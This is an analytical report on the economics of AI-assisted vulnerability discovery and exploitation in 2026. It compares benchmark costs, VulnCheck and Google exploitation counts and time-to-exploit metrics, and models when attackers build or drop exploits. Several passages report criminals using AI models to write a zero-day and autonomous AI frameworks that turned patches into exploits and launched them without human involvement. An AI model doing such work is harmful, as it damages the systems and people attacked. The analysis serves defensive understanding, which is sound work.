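Companies that offer AI models as a service can refuse requests and close accounts. They can't do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If exploit discovery required a closed model, the companies could keep it expensive for criminals by blocking them.

Open-weight models are already close to cheap closed ones, at least at finding flaws. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 real vulnerabilities that an AI system had found earlier. The best closed model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 in four attempts, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash found 62. A mixture of three inexpensive models found 70 for $66, less than a dollar per vulnerability.

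That low price depends on the researchers having told the models which files to examine, usually less than 1,000 lines of code, and on every test containing a real flaw. An attacker searching a whole program has to pay to read the safe files too. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, costs rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5 when agents had to choose their own targets within a wide area. Searching a large codebase could raise costs much more. The cheap models also produced about four distinct reports for each known flaw they found, and someone would have to sort through them. AISLE, which made *HoF-Bench*, sells a system for finding vulnerabilities, and that system discovered all 95 flaws.

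Niels Provos, a security researcher writing for APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, ran a test without such precise hints. He used the open-weight model GLM 5.1 to search a widely used software library, and it found and confirmed a flaw that had been there for 18 years. Searching one codebase cost about $30 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, about the same with GLM 5.1, and $150 with Claude Opus 4.6, whether or not the search found anything.

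Provos ran GLM 5.1 on its developer's computers because a smaller model that fits on an ordinary workstation couldn't do the job. A criminal who wants to avoid every AI provider would therefore need expensive hardware or rented machines. The evidence that open-weight models can handle the later stages of an attack is also weaker. Provos switched to a stronger closed model to study how an attacker could use the flaw, and that model eventually refused to continue with the exploit.

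### The costs that remain

Xiao and colleagues argue that AI has removed most of the difficulty of building n-day exploits, but they acknowledge that an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The attacker then has to make money without getting caught. Only some of these tasks count toward the fixed cost C in the work-averse model.

| Cost | Place in the work-averse model | Published figure from 2026 |
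|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Fixed cost | About $20 for a WordPress plugin; just under $20,000 for the full OpenBSD search |
| Proving it | Fixed cost | Median of $2.83 for known flaws, successes only |
| Building an exploit | Fixed cost | About $2,000 for Windows |
| Making it reliable | Fixed cost | No figure in dollars |
| Delivery | Upkeep, assumed negligible | No comparable figure |
| Avoiding detection | Upkeep, assumed negligible | $75,000 asking price for one tool |
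| Turning access into money | Part of revenue per system | No comparable figure |
| Risk of arrest | Left out | No comparable figure |

Mass attackers mainly use n-days, so cheaper discovery helps them mostly by giving them more public flaws to choose from. Cheaper exploit building directly lowers their own costs.

Delivery to web servers is already cheap, as the millions of wp2shell attempts suggest. Some delivery costs come up front, such as setting up a network of hijacked machines. But an attacker can use the same network for many exploits, so its cost has little effect on the decision to build another exploit.

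Avoiding detection can cost about as much as a zero-day. In the May 2026 listings collected by Positive Technologies, one seller wanted $75,000 for a tool that disguises malicious Windows scripts from security software, while zero-days for the website software Joomla and the teaching platform Moodle were listed at $80,000 and $90,000. Like a delivery network, the disguising tool can serve many exploits. If each new exploit needed its own disguise, that work would belong in C and would raise the cost of a $25 exploit.

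Once attackers get in, they still have to turn access into income. AI is making some of this work cheaper too. The security firm Calif extended wp2shell from control of a website towards control of the server underneath it. Calif's *The WordPress Chain Massacre* reports that this took less than an hour with AI instead of the usual few weeks. But faster technical work doesn't create more buyers for stolen passwords or make victims more willing to pay a ransom. If many attackers break into more systems and sell the access, its price may fall. In the model, halving the revenue from each system doubles the number of systems needed to justify an exploit.

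The model does not include the risk of arrest. A risk that grows with the number of victims has the same effect as lower revenue per system, while a risk that comes with each new campaign has the same effect as a higher fixed cost. Suppose a campaign carries a one in 1,000 chance of an arrest that the attacker would pay $1 million to avoid. That adds $1,000 to the campaign's expected cost. This matters little for a $50,000 exploit, but for a $25 exploit it raises the number of systems needed from 12 to about 490.

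## Whether attackers are using more different exploits

If exploits cost less to build, attackers who care only about profit should build more of them. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers used for the first time rose only slightly in the first half of 2026, and all of the growth seems to have been in software for running websites.

### How cheap exploits could broaden attacks

A lower fixed cost makes software with fewer users worth attacking. In the earlier example, the break-even point fell from 24,000 systems to 12, assuming each system brought in $10 a year. Real incomes may be much lower. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (Herley, 2014) cites a criminal market that paid $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines in developed countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. At those prices, an attacker would have to infect at least 278,000 machines to recover the cost of a $50,000 exploit,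 but no more than 250 to recover the cost of a $25 exploit.

Obscure software may also stay open to attack for longer. Herley points out that attacks on millions of people alert defenders and attract competing criminals. An attacker who breaks into 300 websites through a little-known program may escape notice and so keep making money from each site.

Cheaper exploits could also end attackers' sharing of one pool of exploits, which Allodi and colleagues describe. If 100 criminals buy from a market that offers five exploits, defenders face at most five. If each criminal instead uses AI to build an exploit for one of 40 suitable flaws, picked at random, defenders will face about 37 different exploits. The real number would probably be lower, because most criminals would choose the flaws with the most targets, and people who use the same AI model tend to find the same flaws.

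The biggest change could come from work that attackers now have to repeat for every target. Herley calls attacks that need such work non-scalable, unlike mass attacks such as spam. The attacker has to identify the few profitable targets before spending money on the rest, which is very hard when profitable targets are rare.

Suppose one target in 10,000 would yield $10,000, the others would yield nothing, and each attack costs $500. The attacker breaks even if one attack in 20 succeeds. To do that well, they need a visible sign of a good target, such as an occupation or a postcode. If T is the share of attacks that must succeed and d is the share of good targets in the population, Herley shows that the sign must be about T/d times as common among good targets as among the rest:

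(1/20) / (1/10,000) = 500

Few signs are that informative. The equivalent figure for a mammogram, which doctors have had decades to improve, is about 14.5. Without a very informative sign, the attacker has to skip most of the good targets.

If AI cut the cost of each attack from $500 to $5, one success in 2,000 attacks would be enough, and the attacker could choose targets by a sign only five times as common among good targets as among others. If the cost fell below $1, the attacker could profitably attack everyone, because the average target is worth $1. The dollar amounts are invented, but the two proportions are Herley's.

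Some of the work that attackers repeat for each victim is adapting an exploit to that victim's systems, or looking for vulnerabilities in software that only that victim runs. If AI could do this for a few dollars, a mass attacker could use a different exploit on each victim. Lists of exploited vulnerabilities would miss many of these exploits, because vulnerabilities in software that a company writes for its own use rarely get CVEs.

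The difficulty of turning access into money could still limit attackers. Herley gives the example of stolen bank passwords, which are easy to collect but hard to use because the thief needs money mules, people who pass on the stolen money. Each mule can make only one or two transfers. If mules are scarce, extra exploits won't bring in more money.

### Why a few exploits may still be enough

An attacker who can already break into a program gains little from a second exploit for the same version, however cheap it is. Old flaws such as SMBGhost also remain unpatched on some machines for years, so attackers have plenty of targets without building new exploits.

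Data from desktop computers show no sign of a surge. Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, still listed two 2025 flaws in the file compression program WinRAR among the exploits it described for the second quarter of 2026. The number of Windows users who encountered any exploit fell slightly that quarter, to its lowest level in 18 months. But attackers may have moved from desktops to servers, and the number of users doesn't measure how many different exploits they encountered.

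But attackers can add new exploits and keep the old ones, as the operators of RondoDox did, so the survival of old exploits isn't evidence against diversification. The number of exploits attackers add would be better evidence.

### VulnCheck's count for the first half of 2026

In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found the first evidence of attacks on 495 vulnerabilities, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of published CVEs rose by 45% over the same period, so the ratio of newly attacked vulnerabilities to newly published ones fell to 1.4%, about half its peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023.

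VulnCheck's total of 884 new entries on its KEV list for 2025 implies that it added about 434 in the first half of that year, so the increase in the first half of 2026 was about 14%. This is much slower growth than Condon reported for early 2026, when new entries were up 59% on a year earlier.

If a shortage of known flaws had been limiting attackers, 45% more flaws should have led them to attack many more. The small increase suggests that attackers already had more flaws than they wanted, as Allodi and colleagues' model implies. But the ratio, like the 1% share for 2025, can fall just because researchers publish more CVEs.

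Some of the effect may also be delayed. VulnCheck cautions that attacks often begin months or years after a vulnerability is published, and 148 of the 495 vulnerabilities had been public for more than a year. Attackers may not exploit many of the vulnerabilities published in 2026 until 2027 or later.

These figures measure how many different vulnerabilities attackers use, not how attacks are divided among them. Each vulnerability enters the count once, at the first evidence of an attack, whether attackers use it once or 11 million times. Suppose attackers make a million attempts in a year with ten exploits, and 900,000 of those attempts use the same one. The next year, they repeat those attempts and also use ten new exploits 1,000 times each. The number of exploits doubles, but the favourite's share of attempts falls only from 90% to 89%.

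Attacks could also become much more varied while the first-time count stayed at zero, if attackers spread their attempts evenly over the ten exploits they already had. The count doesn't include when attackers stop using an exploit, so faster turnover could raise it even if they never had more exploits in use at once.

### All the growth was in website software

About 165 of the 495 vulnerabilities, or a third, were in content management systems, which people use to build and run websites. Most of these were in WordPress plugins, but attackers also exploited flaws in other systems, such as Drupal, Ghost and Kentico Xperience. VulnCheck counted 163 vulnerabilities in content management systems in all of 2025. Other software accounted for about 330 of the 495, compared with an average of 360 in each half of 2025. So attackers appear to have exploited slightly fewer different vulnerabilities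 outside website software, if VulnCheck categorized them the same way in both years.

Under the work-averse model, attackers would diversify their exploits first against WordPress plugins. TrendAI and CHT Security found critical plugin flaws with AI for about $20 each, and many plugins have too few users to justify an expensive exploit. A criminal who already attacks WordPress sites can also deliver a new plugin exploit and make money from the hacked sites in the same way as before, so the exploit is almost the only new expense.

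Better reporting could produce the same pattern. VulnCheck links the increase since 2024 to three WordPress security organisations, Patchstack, Wordfence and WPScan, which began issuing many more CVEs for plugins. An exploited flaw without a CVE may never be counted, so issuing more CVEs can raise the count even if attackers behave as before. Patchstack was the first to report attacks on 70 of the 495 vulnerabilities, more than any of the other 78 sources, and Wordfence was first for another 20.

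AI may have contributed even if criminals didn't use it, because researchers can use it to find plugin flaws cheaply, and publishing those flaws gives attackers more n-days to choose from.

Attackers also choose targets based on what people install. VulnCheck counted 28 newly attacked vulnerabilities in AI products, including tools for building models and running agents, and its decoys recorded attacks on ten of them. Some intruders stole passwords and keys, and some used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. These products are new targets that often hold valuable credentials, so attackers would have reason to write exploits for them even if exploits had not become cheaper.

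### Flaws that defenders found with AI

In VulnCheck's study, Patrick Garrity also checked whether attackers use the flaws that AI finds. He combined a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative with a personal list of CVEs credited to Anthropic. The combined list had 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, and VulnCheck's decoys had recorded attacks on four.

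VulnCheck concludes that AI-found flaws are no more likely than others to be attacked, because attackers have exploited 1.3% of them, close to the overall ratio of 1.4%. The 1.3% is also lower than the ratio in earlier years (Garrity, 2026, *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). But it is based on only 14 exploited flaws, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%.

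The comparison also mixes flaws of different ages. The 1.4% is the number of vulnerabilities that attackers first used in those six months, including old ones, divided by the number of CVEs published in the same period. Without the 148 vulnerabilities that had been public for more than a year, the ratio is about 1.0%, and some of the remaining flaws date from 2025. AI-found flaws are mostly recent, so attackers may have used them slightly more often than other flaws of the same age, but fourteen cases are too few to tell.

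The figure was even lower for Anthropic's own searches. The company reported 23,019 findings in May 2026 from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI. Garrity could trace 126 of them to published CVEs, and only one of those to an attack. The rate should be calculated from the 126 published CVEs, which gives 0.8%, because nobody can match an attack to a finding that Anthropic has not made public.

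Even a precise attack rate for these flaws would be a poor guide to the flaws that criminals find. Researchers usually report a flaw when they find it, so the patch starts removing targets before most attackers know the flaw exists. A criminal who finds one keeps it secret and can attack every system that has it. Researchers also often choose software because society depends on it, as Anthropic did when it searched OpenBSD, while mass attackers want flaws that are easy to turn into money.

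A flaw that a criminal finds with AI won't appear among the 1,061 unless someone catches the attack and can tell that AI was involved. AI can also help attackers exploit flaws that people found without it, and the study would count those exploits as unrelated to AI.

### Criminals build a zero-day with AI

In May 2026, Google disclosed what it believes is the first zero-day exploit that attackers developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), several prominent cybercriminals were working together on a mass campaign. Their exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. Google reported the flaw to the vendor and thinks it may have stopped the campaign before the criminals used the exploit. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the vendor has patched the flaw and that the criminals'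 own errors probably also hindered the campaign.

Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't think the model was its own Gemini. The code had long explanatory comments, an invented severity score and a tidy, textbook-like style. This is good evidence that AI wrote the code, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the exploit. Google also argues that the flaw was the kind of logic mistake that AI models are good at noticing and older search tools tend to miss.

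Mass attackers have mainly used n-days, so a group developing its own zero-day for a mass campaign is a significant change. But this exploit required a valid username and password, so it could reach only a fraction of the systems that ran the tool. The errors also suggest that the criminals hadn't worked out how to make an exploit reliable. Google doesn't estimate how much they spent.

Other attackers have used AI to work through flaws that are already public. The May report describes APT45, a North Korean hacking group, using AI to analyse known vulnerabilities one after another and test exploits for them. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks this gave APT45 a stronger collection of exploits than it could practically manage without AI. In November, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that Google had found an AI system exploiting patched flaws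 with no human involvement.

Such cases still seem to be a minority. Rapid7 found AI in 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026 (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). The true share may be higher, because AI-written exploits can look the same in use as human-written ones.

Some criminals were already keeping exploits to themselves before these cases. VulnCheck linked 39 vulnerabilities to ransomware attacks in 2025, and about a third of them still had no public or commercial exploit code in January 2026. Large ransoms can pay for such exploits, as they do for Cl0p. AI would have to lower the cost much further before criminals who earn a few cents per machine could afford them.

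### Google's September 2026 report

Google Threat Intelligence Group's broader study, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026), compares the vulnerabilities disclosed each month with those that Google knows attackers have used. Its methods are probably similar to those of the group's earlier review of zero-days in 2025. That review combined the group's own research with reliable public reports, and counted a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it before a public patch existed.

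| Monthly count | Earlier figure | 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August) |
| High-risk vulnerabilities disclosed | 131 (January 2026) | 350 (August) |
| Vulnerabilities exploited | 10.5 (average for 2025) | 18 (average, January–August) |
| Zero-days exploited | 8 (average for 2025) | 11 (average, January–August) |

The number of exploited vulnerabilities rose by about 71%. Subtracting the zero-days leaves 2.5 n-days a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026, so n-days account for about 60% of the increase. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers exploited a total of 141 vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

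Google suggests that attackers may find it easier to use AI to turn patches and public exploit code into working attacks than to look for new zero-days. This fits the low cost of building n-day exploits with AI, but the monthly counts don't show whether attackers used AI or built the extra exploits by hand.

The study also covers the kinds of flaws that AI finds, and Mascellino (2026) reports the results for January to August in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. The risk ratings are Google's own, not CVSS scores.

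| Share of vulnerabilities | Probably found with AI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Remainder (higher risk) | 3% | 3% |
| Could let an attacker run code remotely | 50% | 26% |

The last row suggests that AI-found flaws are more useful to criminals, because remote code execution often lets an attacker take over a machine. But AI-found flaws were no more likely than others to be rated above medium. Google reserves the high rating for flaws that attackers can exploit reliably and widely, with a direct effect on security and no major obstacles. Mass attackers want flaws like these, and by this measure AI hadn't made them a larger share of what researchers find.

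Google thinks these differences largely arise because researchers often point their AI systems at critical infrastructure. It also warns that public data don't identify some flaws as AI-found. Those flaws end up in the comparison group, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

The number of high-risk disclosures still rose by 167%, to about 3% of the total. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google attributes the rise partly to a wider range of affected vendors. This gives attackers more opportunities to diversify, but isn't evidence that they have done so. Google found that attacks were still concentrated on systems at the edge of companies' networks, and 14% of the exploited vulnerabilities were in edge and security devices.

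Google's main example of attackers using an AI-found flaw looks more like reuse than diversification. Hacktron AI used an autonomous AI system to find a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more within a week. Because all six groups used the same flaw, their attacks add only one to Google's count. Google calls such attacks on AI-found flaws an early indicator, not an established trend.

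### How far the two studies disagree

Google's 71% rise and VulnCheck's 10% rise are similar in absolute terms. Google's count rose by 7.5 vulnerabilities a month, or 45 over half a year, and VulnCheck's half-year total also rose by 45, from about 450 to 495. The exact match is a coincidence, and the vulnerabilities may not be the same ones. Google's percentage is higher because it counts fewer vulnerabilities, 18 a month compared with more than 80 for VulnCheck.

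VulnCheck counts flaws of any age, while Google counts only those that became public in the same period. VulnCheck took its first reports from 79 sources, including its own decoys, and Google seems to require stronger evidence. Google had confirmed attacks on only a handful of the more than 1,500 flaws in AI software disclosed in 2026, but VulnCheck had counted 28 attacked flaws in AI products by the end of June.

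The studies disagree about new vulnerabilities. In Google's data, the number of new flaws exploited was about a quarter of 1% of the number of published CVEs in both 2025 and 2026, so exploitation roughly kept pace with disclosure. In VulnCheck's data, about 200 flaws were attacked within a month of publication in 2026, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025. Far more flaws were published in 2026, so the share attacked that quickly fell.

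Google's and VulnCheck's findings may differ partly because VulnCheck's data end in June. Google counted 22 zero-days in August, twice its monthly average for the year. Without August, its 2026 average falls to about 9.4 a month, only slightly above the 8 of 2025. Google's researchers may also see a change among skilled intruders that doesn't show up in VulnCheck's much larger count.

Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, counted 73 exploited vulnerabilities from 45 vendors in August, 14% fewer than in July. This is consistent with Google's figure, because zero-days can increase while the total falls, but it is a reason not to treat August as the start of a general surge.

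Both studies are therefore consistent with a modest increase in the range of vulnerabilities that attackers use. Google's claim that AI is "measurably changing" the pace and types of vulnerabilities is well supported for discovery, but its evidence for exploitation is a rise that may have other causes. VulnCheck overstates the opposite case when it calls AI-assisted discovery overhyped, because its evidence comes mostly from flaws that defenders found and reported. Neither study measures how many attacks used each exploit, so a few old exploits could still account for most attacks.

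## Whether attackers are changing exploits sooner

Attackers can speed up by attacking a flaw sooner after it becomes public or by dropping old exploits sooner. Only the second would end exploit reuse. An attacker who exploits every new flaw within a day but never drops an old exploit reuses more exploits than before. Nearly all published figures measure how soon attacks start, usually called "time to exploit", and these figures seem to contradict each other.

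### Why the published times disagree

Mandiant, Google's incident response company, measures the time from a patch's release to the first known attack. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports an estimated mean of −7 days for 2025, so on average the first known attack came a week before the patch. VulnCheck instead reports a median of 80 days for the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025.

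| Source | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher, for Mandiant | Patch release | First known attack | Mean of −7 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication | First evidence of an attack | Median of 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Zero Day Clock | CVE publication | First record of an exploit | Median of four hours (2024) |

Zero Day Clock measures the time from a vulnerability's publication to the earliest exploit date in any of its sources, and counts exploits that predate publication as zero. Its sources include VulnCheck's database of public exploit code, so a researcher can end the count by publishing a proof of concept, even if no attack has occurred. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that the median fell from 771 days in 2018 to 84 days in 2021 and four hours in 2024.

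Much of that fall may come from better records. A March 2026 critique of Zero Day Clock on the Jericho blog points out that almost nobody kept lists of exploited vulnerabilities in 2018. A flaw that attackers exploited within a week that year, but that was first listed in 2021, would seem to have taken them about three years to exploit.

### What lies behind minus seven days

Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024 and −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Negative values mean that exploitation began before a patch was released. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives figures for the years between, 32 days in 2021–22 and five in 2023. Most of the decline happened before AI could build reliable exploits, and Mandiant didn't consider 2025 a year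 in which AI directly caused breaches.

The five-day mean time-to-exploit is lowered by zero-days and raised by n-days. Zero-days made up 97 of the 138 vulnerabilities in Mandiant's 2023 analysis, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024). The n-days took attackers much longer to exploit than the five-day mean. StackHawk (2026), a security company, cites Google's finding that attackers had exploited 12% of already public flaws within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month.

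A change in the mix of zero-days and n-days can therefore move the mean even if no attacker gets faster. Suppose attackers always exploit zero-days 25 days before the patch and n-days 35 days after it. If 60% of the flaws are zero-days, the mean is −1 day. If 70% are, it is −7. These numbers are invented, but they show that the mean can be −7 even when no flaw is exploited a week before its patch. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) goes too far in taking the mean as evidence that attackers often exploit flaws a week before a patch exists.

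The mix can't explain the whole fall since 2023, though. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026) counted 100 zero-days in 2023, when the mean was still five days, and 90 in 2025. Attackers may have started using zero-days longer before the patch, or exploiting n-days sooner after it.

Averages also depend on how analysts treat extreme values. Mandiant left 15 unusually slow cases out of the five-day mean for 2023, according to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*. Recent years also look faster because attacks that come late aren't in the data yet. Those missing attacks can push a mean that includes zero-days below zero, although StackHawk argues that they can only pull an average towards zero. If attackers exploit one flaw 10 days before disclosure and another 100 days after it, the mean is 45 days, but anyone who calculates it before the second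 attack gets −10 days.

If AI mainly helps attackers with n-days, Mandiant's mean could rise. In Google's monthly counts, zero-days fell from about 76% of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 to 61% in the first eight months of 2026, because the number of n-days grew faster. With the invented timings above, that change would move the mean from about −11 days to −2, making exploitation look slower even though attackers were using more flaws of both kinds.

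### Why VulnCheck's median fell

VulnCheck's figure is much higher than Mandiant's mainly because VulnCheck's covers flaws of any age, while Mandiant's 2023 analysis covered only flaws disclosed that year. The breakdown by age also explains why the median fell.

| First evidence of an attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
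| 1–31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32–365 days after | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year after | 36% | 30% |

Attackers had exploited about the same share of these flaws by day 31 in both periods, 38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The median fell because a larger share of the remaining flaws were less than a year old. The trend reverses when flaws that had been public for more than a year are left out, with attackers having exploited 60% of the rest by day 31 in 2025 and 55% in 2026.

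The median could have fallen because more flaws were published, even if attackers got no faster, though VulnCheck describes the drop as faster exploitation. If researchers publish 45% more flaws and attackers exploit the same fraction at each age, a larger share of the exploited flaws will be new. The number of flaws attacked within 31 days of publication also stayed at about 200, as in earlier years.

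Within that first month, attacks shifted from zero-days towards n-days. The share of flaws with attacks by publication day fell from 28.93% to 23.43%. In half of 2026, 75 flaws were first attacked 1–31 days after publication, compared with 80 in all of 2025, which is nearly twice the rate. Attackers using AI to build exploits from patches would produce this pattern, but so would organisations publishing CVEs sooner, because some attacks that used to precede publication would then follow it.

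### Exploits from patches and rumours

A patch protects the owners who install it, but attackers who can compare the program before and after the patch can see what the vendor changed, which often indicates where the flaw was. It used to take an expert to work out what the change fixed and how to exploit the unpatched version. AI can now do much of this work cheaply, as Anyday Security's $25 median suggests.

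In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described criminals automatically turning security patches into exploits. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that Google found the AI framework on a server the attackers had left exposed. The framework compared popular web applications before and after each patch announcement, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it with no human involvement. Two months earlier, Google had not seen a fully autonomous system of this kind used against real targets.

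The server also held data stolen from victims, and the attackers seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. It is not clear how many of the break-ins used exploits that the framework built. Other tools on the server removed backdoors left by rival attackers. If rivals routinely remove each other's access, a criminal has another reason to break in early, but also a reason to return later with an old exploit.

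In a case from late August, attackers combined two flaws in PaperCut, software that manages office printers, and used them as zero-days. Within a day of disclosure, researchers had used AI to build working exploits. A campaign that the security company GreyNoise tracked four days after disclosure later hit hundreds of organisations, and Riley reports that its operators probably used AI to build their exploits too. Mandiant's method would give PaperCut a negative time to exploit because it uses the date of the first attack, and so doesn't reflect the mass campaign that came after disclosure.

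Attackers may not even need the patch to find a flaw. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, found that AI agents could locate a flaw from a rough idea of it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his conclusion that an attacker could have been using the flaw well before the public patch. Open-source projects usually keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix, but they have to tell some people, such as those who distribute the software. The programmer Simon Willison says such embargoes may no longer work if a hint is enough to find the flaw.

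This is one maintainer's experience with open-source code, which anyone can search. It is consistent with the tests in which AI searches cost much less when researchers told the models where to look. A rumour about a vulnerability lowers the cost of discovery in the same way but, unlike a patch, doesn't protect any systems.

Attackers gain more from building an exploit quickly when owners patch quickly. If owners patch 90% of systems in six months, an attacker who needs five days to build the exploit loses about 6% of the targets. If owners patch 90% in ten days, the same attacker loses 68%. AI's speed is therefore most valuable against software that updates quickly, and saving a few days makes little difference against neglected systems, where old exploits already last longest.

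### When an attacker would drop an exploit

In the work-averse model, an attacker should drop an exploit when it brings in less than its upkeep. If the exploit can reach N·Δθ systems at launch, each earns r a year, and upkeep costs u a year, this happens after

(1/λ) · ln(r·N·Δθ/u)

years, where λ is again the rate at which patches and signatures close systems. Take an exploit that starts with 100,000 open systems, earns $10 a year from each and costs $500 a year to keep up. At the patching rate in the main example, the attacker would drop it after about 20 months. Twice the patching rate would cut that to 10 months. Ten times the upkeep would cut it only to 14 months, because the number of open systems falls so quickly that the attacker soon reaches even the higher limit.

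The fixed cost of a new exploit doesn't appear in this formula. Cheaper exploits therefore lead attackers to replace old ones sooner only if they also change patching or upkeep, or if attackers can't run many exploits at once. For instance, an attacker with a limited number of machines for delivering attacks might use them for whichever exploits earn most, so a new exploit would replace the least profitable old one.

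A new exploit can also make an old one redundant. Suppose version 7 of a program has a flaw that version 8 fixes, and someone then finds another flaw that has been in every version for 17 years. An exploit for that flaw works on both versions, so the attacker no longer needs the old exploit if the new one is equally reliable. AI has found several flaws this old. But an old exploit that costs almost nothing to keep is still useful as a spare, especially once defenders have a signature for the new one.

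Better detection would shorten an exploit's life mainly by raising its upkeep costs. Using AI could also make attackers easier to catch. According to Riley, unrestricted autonomous frameworks leave a noisy trail, which for now helps defenders detect them. But no data on upkeep costs over time has been published, so nobody can say whether detection has made old exploits less profitable.

### How long secret flaws last

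The greatest threat to a zero-day is that someone else will find the flaw and report it. Two studies from 2017 gave very different estimates of how often this happened before AI search became common.

Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. They estimated that an exploit and its vulnerability lasted 6.9 years on average after initial discovery. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a typical collection of zero-days after one year.

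In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mainly from browsers and phone software. They estimated that 15–20% of them were found independently by at least two people within a year. For Android, the rate reached about 20% within 90 days.

The difference is partly due to where the flaws came from. RAND studied a private collection of exploits, which its owners had reason to keep secret, while Herr and colleagues studied flaws reported to vendors. Many researchers search the same popular programs with similar tools, and they tend to find the same easy flaws. Exploit developers can avoid those and look for flaws that others will miss.

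At RAND's rate, about 84% of a collection of flaws would still be secret after three years. At 20% a year, about half would be. If AI search raised the rate to 50% a year, only one in eight would be.

If attackers and defenders both thoroughly searched nearly all the world's software, attackers should eventually have few secret flaws left, because defenders would find most of the same ones. The two sides rarely find the same flaws when each examines only a tiny part of the code.

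The early effect can be the opposite. Suppose some software contains 1,000 usable flaws, and attackers and defenders search it equally well but independently.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Found by attackers | Still secret from defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | About 10 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 |
| 90% | 900 | 90 |
| 99% | 990 | About 10 |

As both sides get better at searching, a smaller share of the flaws attackers find stays secret, but the number of secret flaws rises until each side finds half of all flaws. In this example, attackers don't drop back to their original ten secret flaws until both sides find 99%. Defenders will do better than this if they search first, or if both sides use the same AI models and find the same flaws, and worse if attackers concentrate on code that defenders have neglected.

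Patching a flaw in software already in use turns a zero-day into an n-day, which attackers can still exploit on machines that haven't installed the patch. More searching by defenders could therefore shorten the life of secret exploits while giving mass attackers more public flaws to use. That would change if developers used AI to find the flaws before releasing the software.

### Quick use instead of hoarding

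A zero-day that will probably stay secret for years is worth saving for a few valuable victims. If the attacker expects someone else to find the flaw soon, the best choice may be to attack as many systems as possible before that happens.

In an invented example, an exploit earns $100,000 a year if its owner uses it quietly. One wide campaign would earn $250,000 at once, but would alert the vendor and end the exploit's value. If h is the yearly rate at which others find the flaw and the owner discounts future income at 20% a year, quiet use is worth

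$100,000/(h + 0.2)

With RAND's 5.7% chance of discovery in the first year, that comes to about $387,000, so the owner should stay quiet. With a 50% chance, it falls to $112,000, so the owner should run the campaign. The two choices are worth the same at a chance of about 18%. A well-founded fear that someone will soon find the flaw can therefore be enough reason to run the campaign, even if the owner doesn't know that anyone has found it.

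Google Threat Intelligence Group expects AI to change zero-day economics, leading to more mass exploitation and extortion, and more activity by groups that used to guard their zero-days and use them sparingly. The criminals whose AI-built zero-day Google found in May 2026 were planning a mass campaign. But one planned campaign isn't enough to show a trend, and Cl0p was already using zero-days in short, wide campaigns in 2023.

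Rapid7's *New Report* (2026) found that 62% of the vulnerabilities exploited in the second quarter of 2026 needed no user interaction, up from 53% a year earlier. Attackers can automate exploits for such flaws from start to finish and use them quickly against many targets, because they don't have to wait for a person to open a file or click a link.

Other attackers may keep using an exploit after the first attacker drops it. Help Net Security's account of Mandiant's 2025 investigations says at least two groups exploited the SharePoint vulnerabilities as zero-days, and three more exploited them after the patches came out. Other attackers used a flaw in SAP's business software as a zero-day, and several suspected Chinese spying groups exploited it after the patch. If a zero-day's owner switches to short campaigns, that owner will replace exploits faster, but other attackers may just start reusing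 the old ones sooner.

### Adding exploits without dropping old ones

There is good evidence that attackers are adding exploits, though at a modest pace. VulnCheck's and Google's counts both rose in 2026. Rapid7 found about 40 newly exploited severe vulnerabilities in the second quarter, slightly more than its 2025 average of 36.5 per quarter (146 for the year). Disclosures of severe vulnerabilities had doubled from a year earlier, so attackers exploited only a small share of the additional vulnerabilities.

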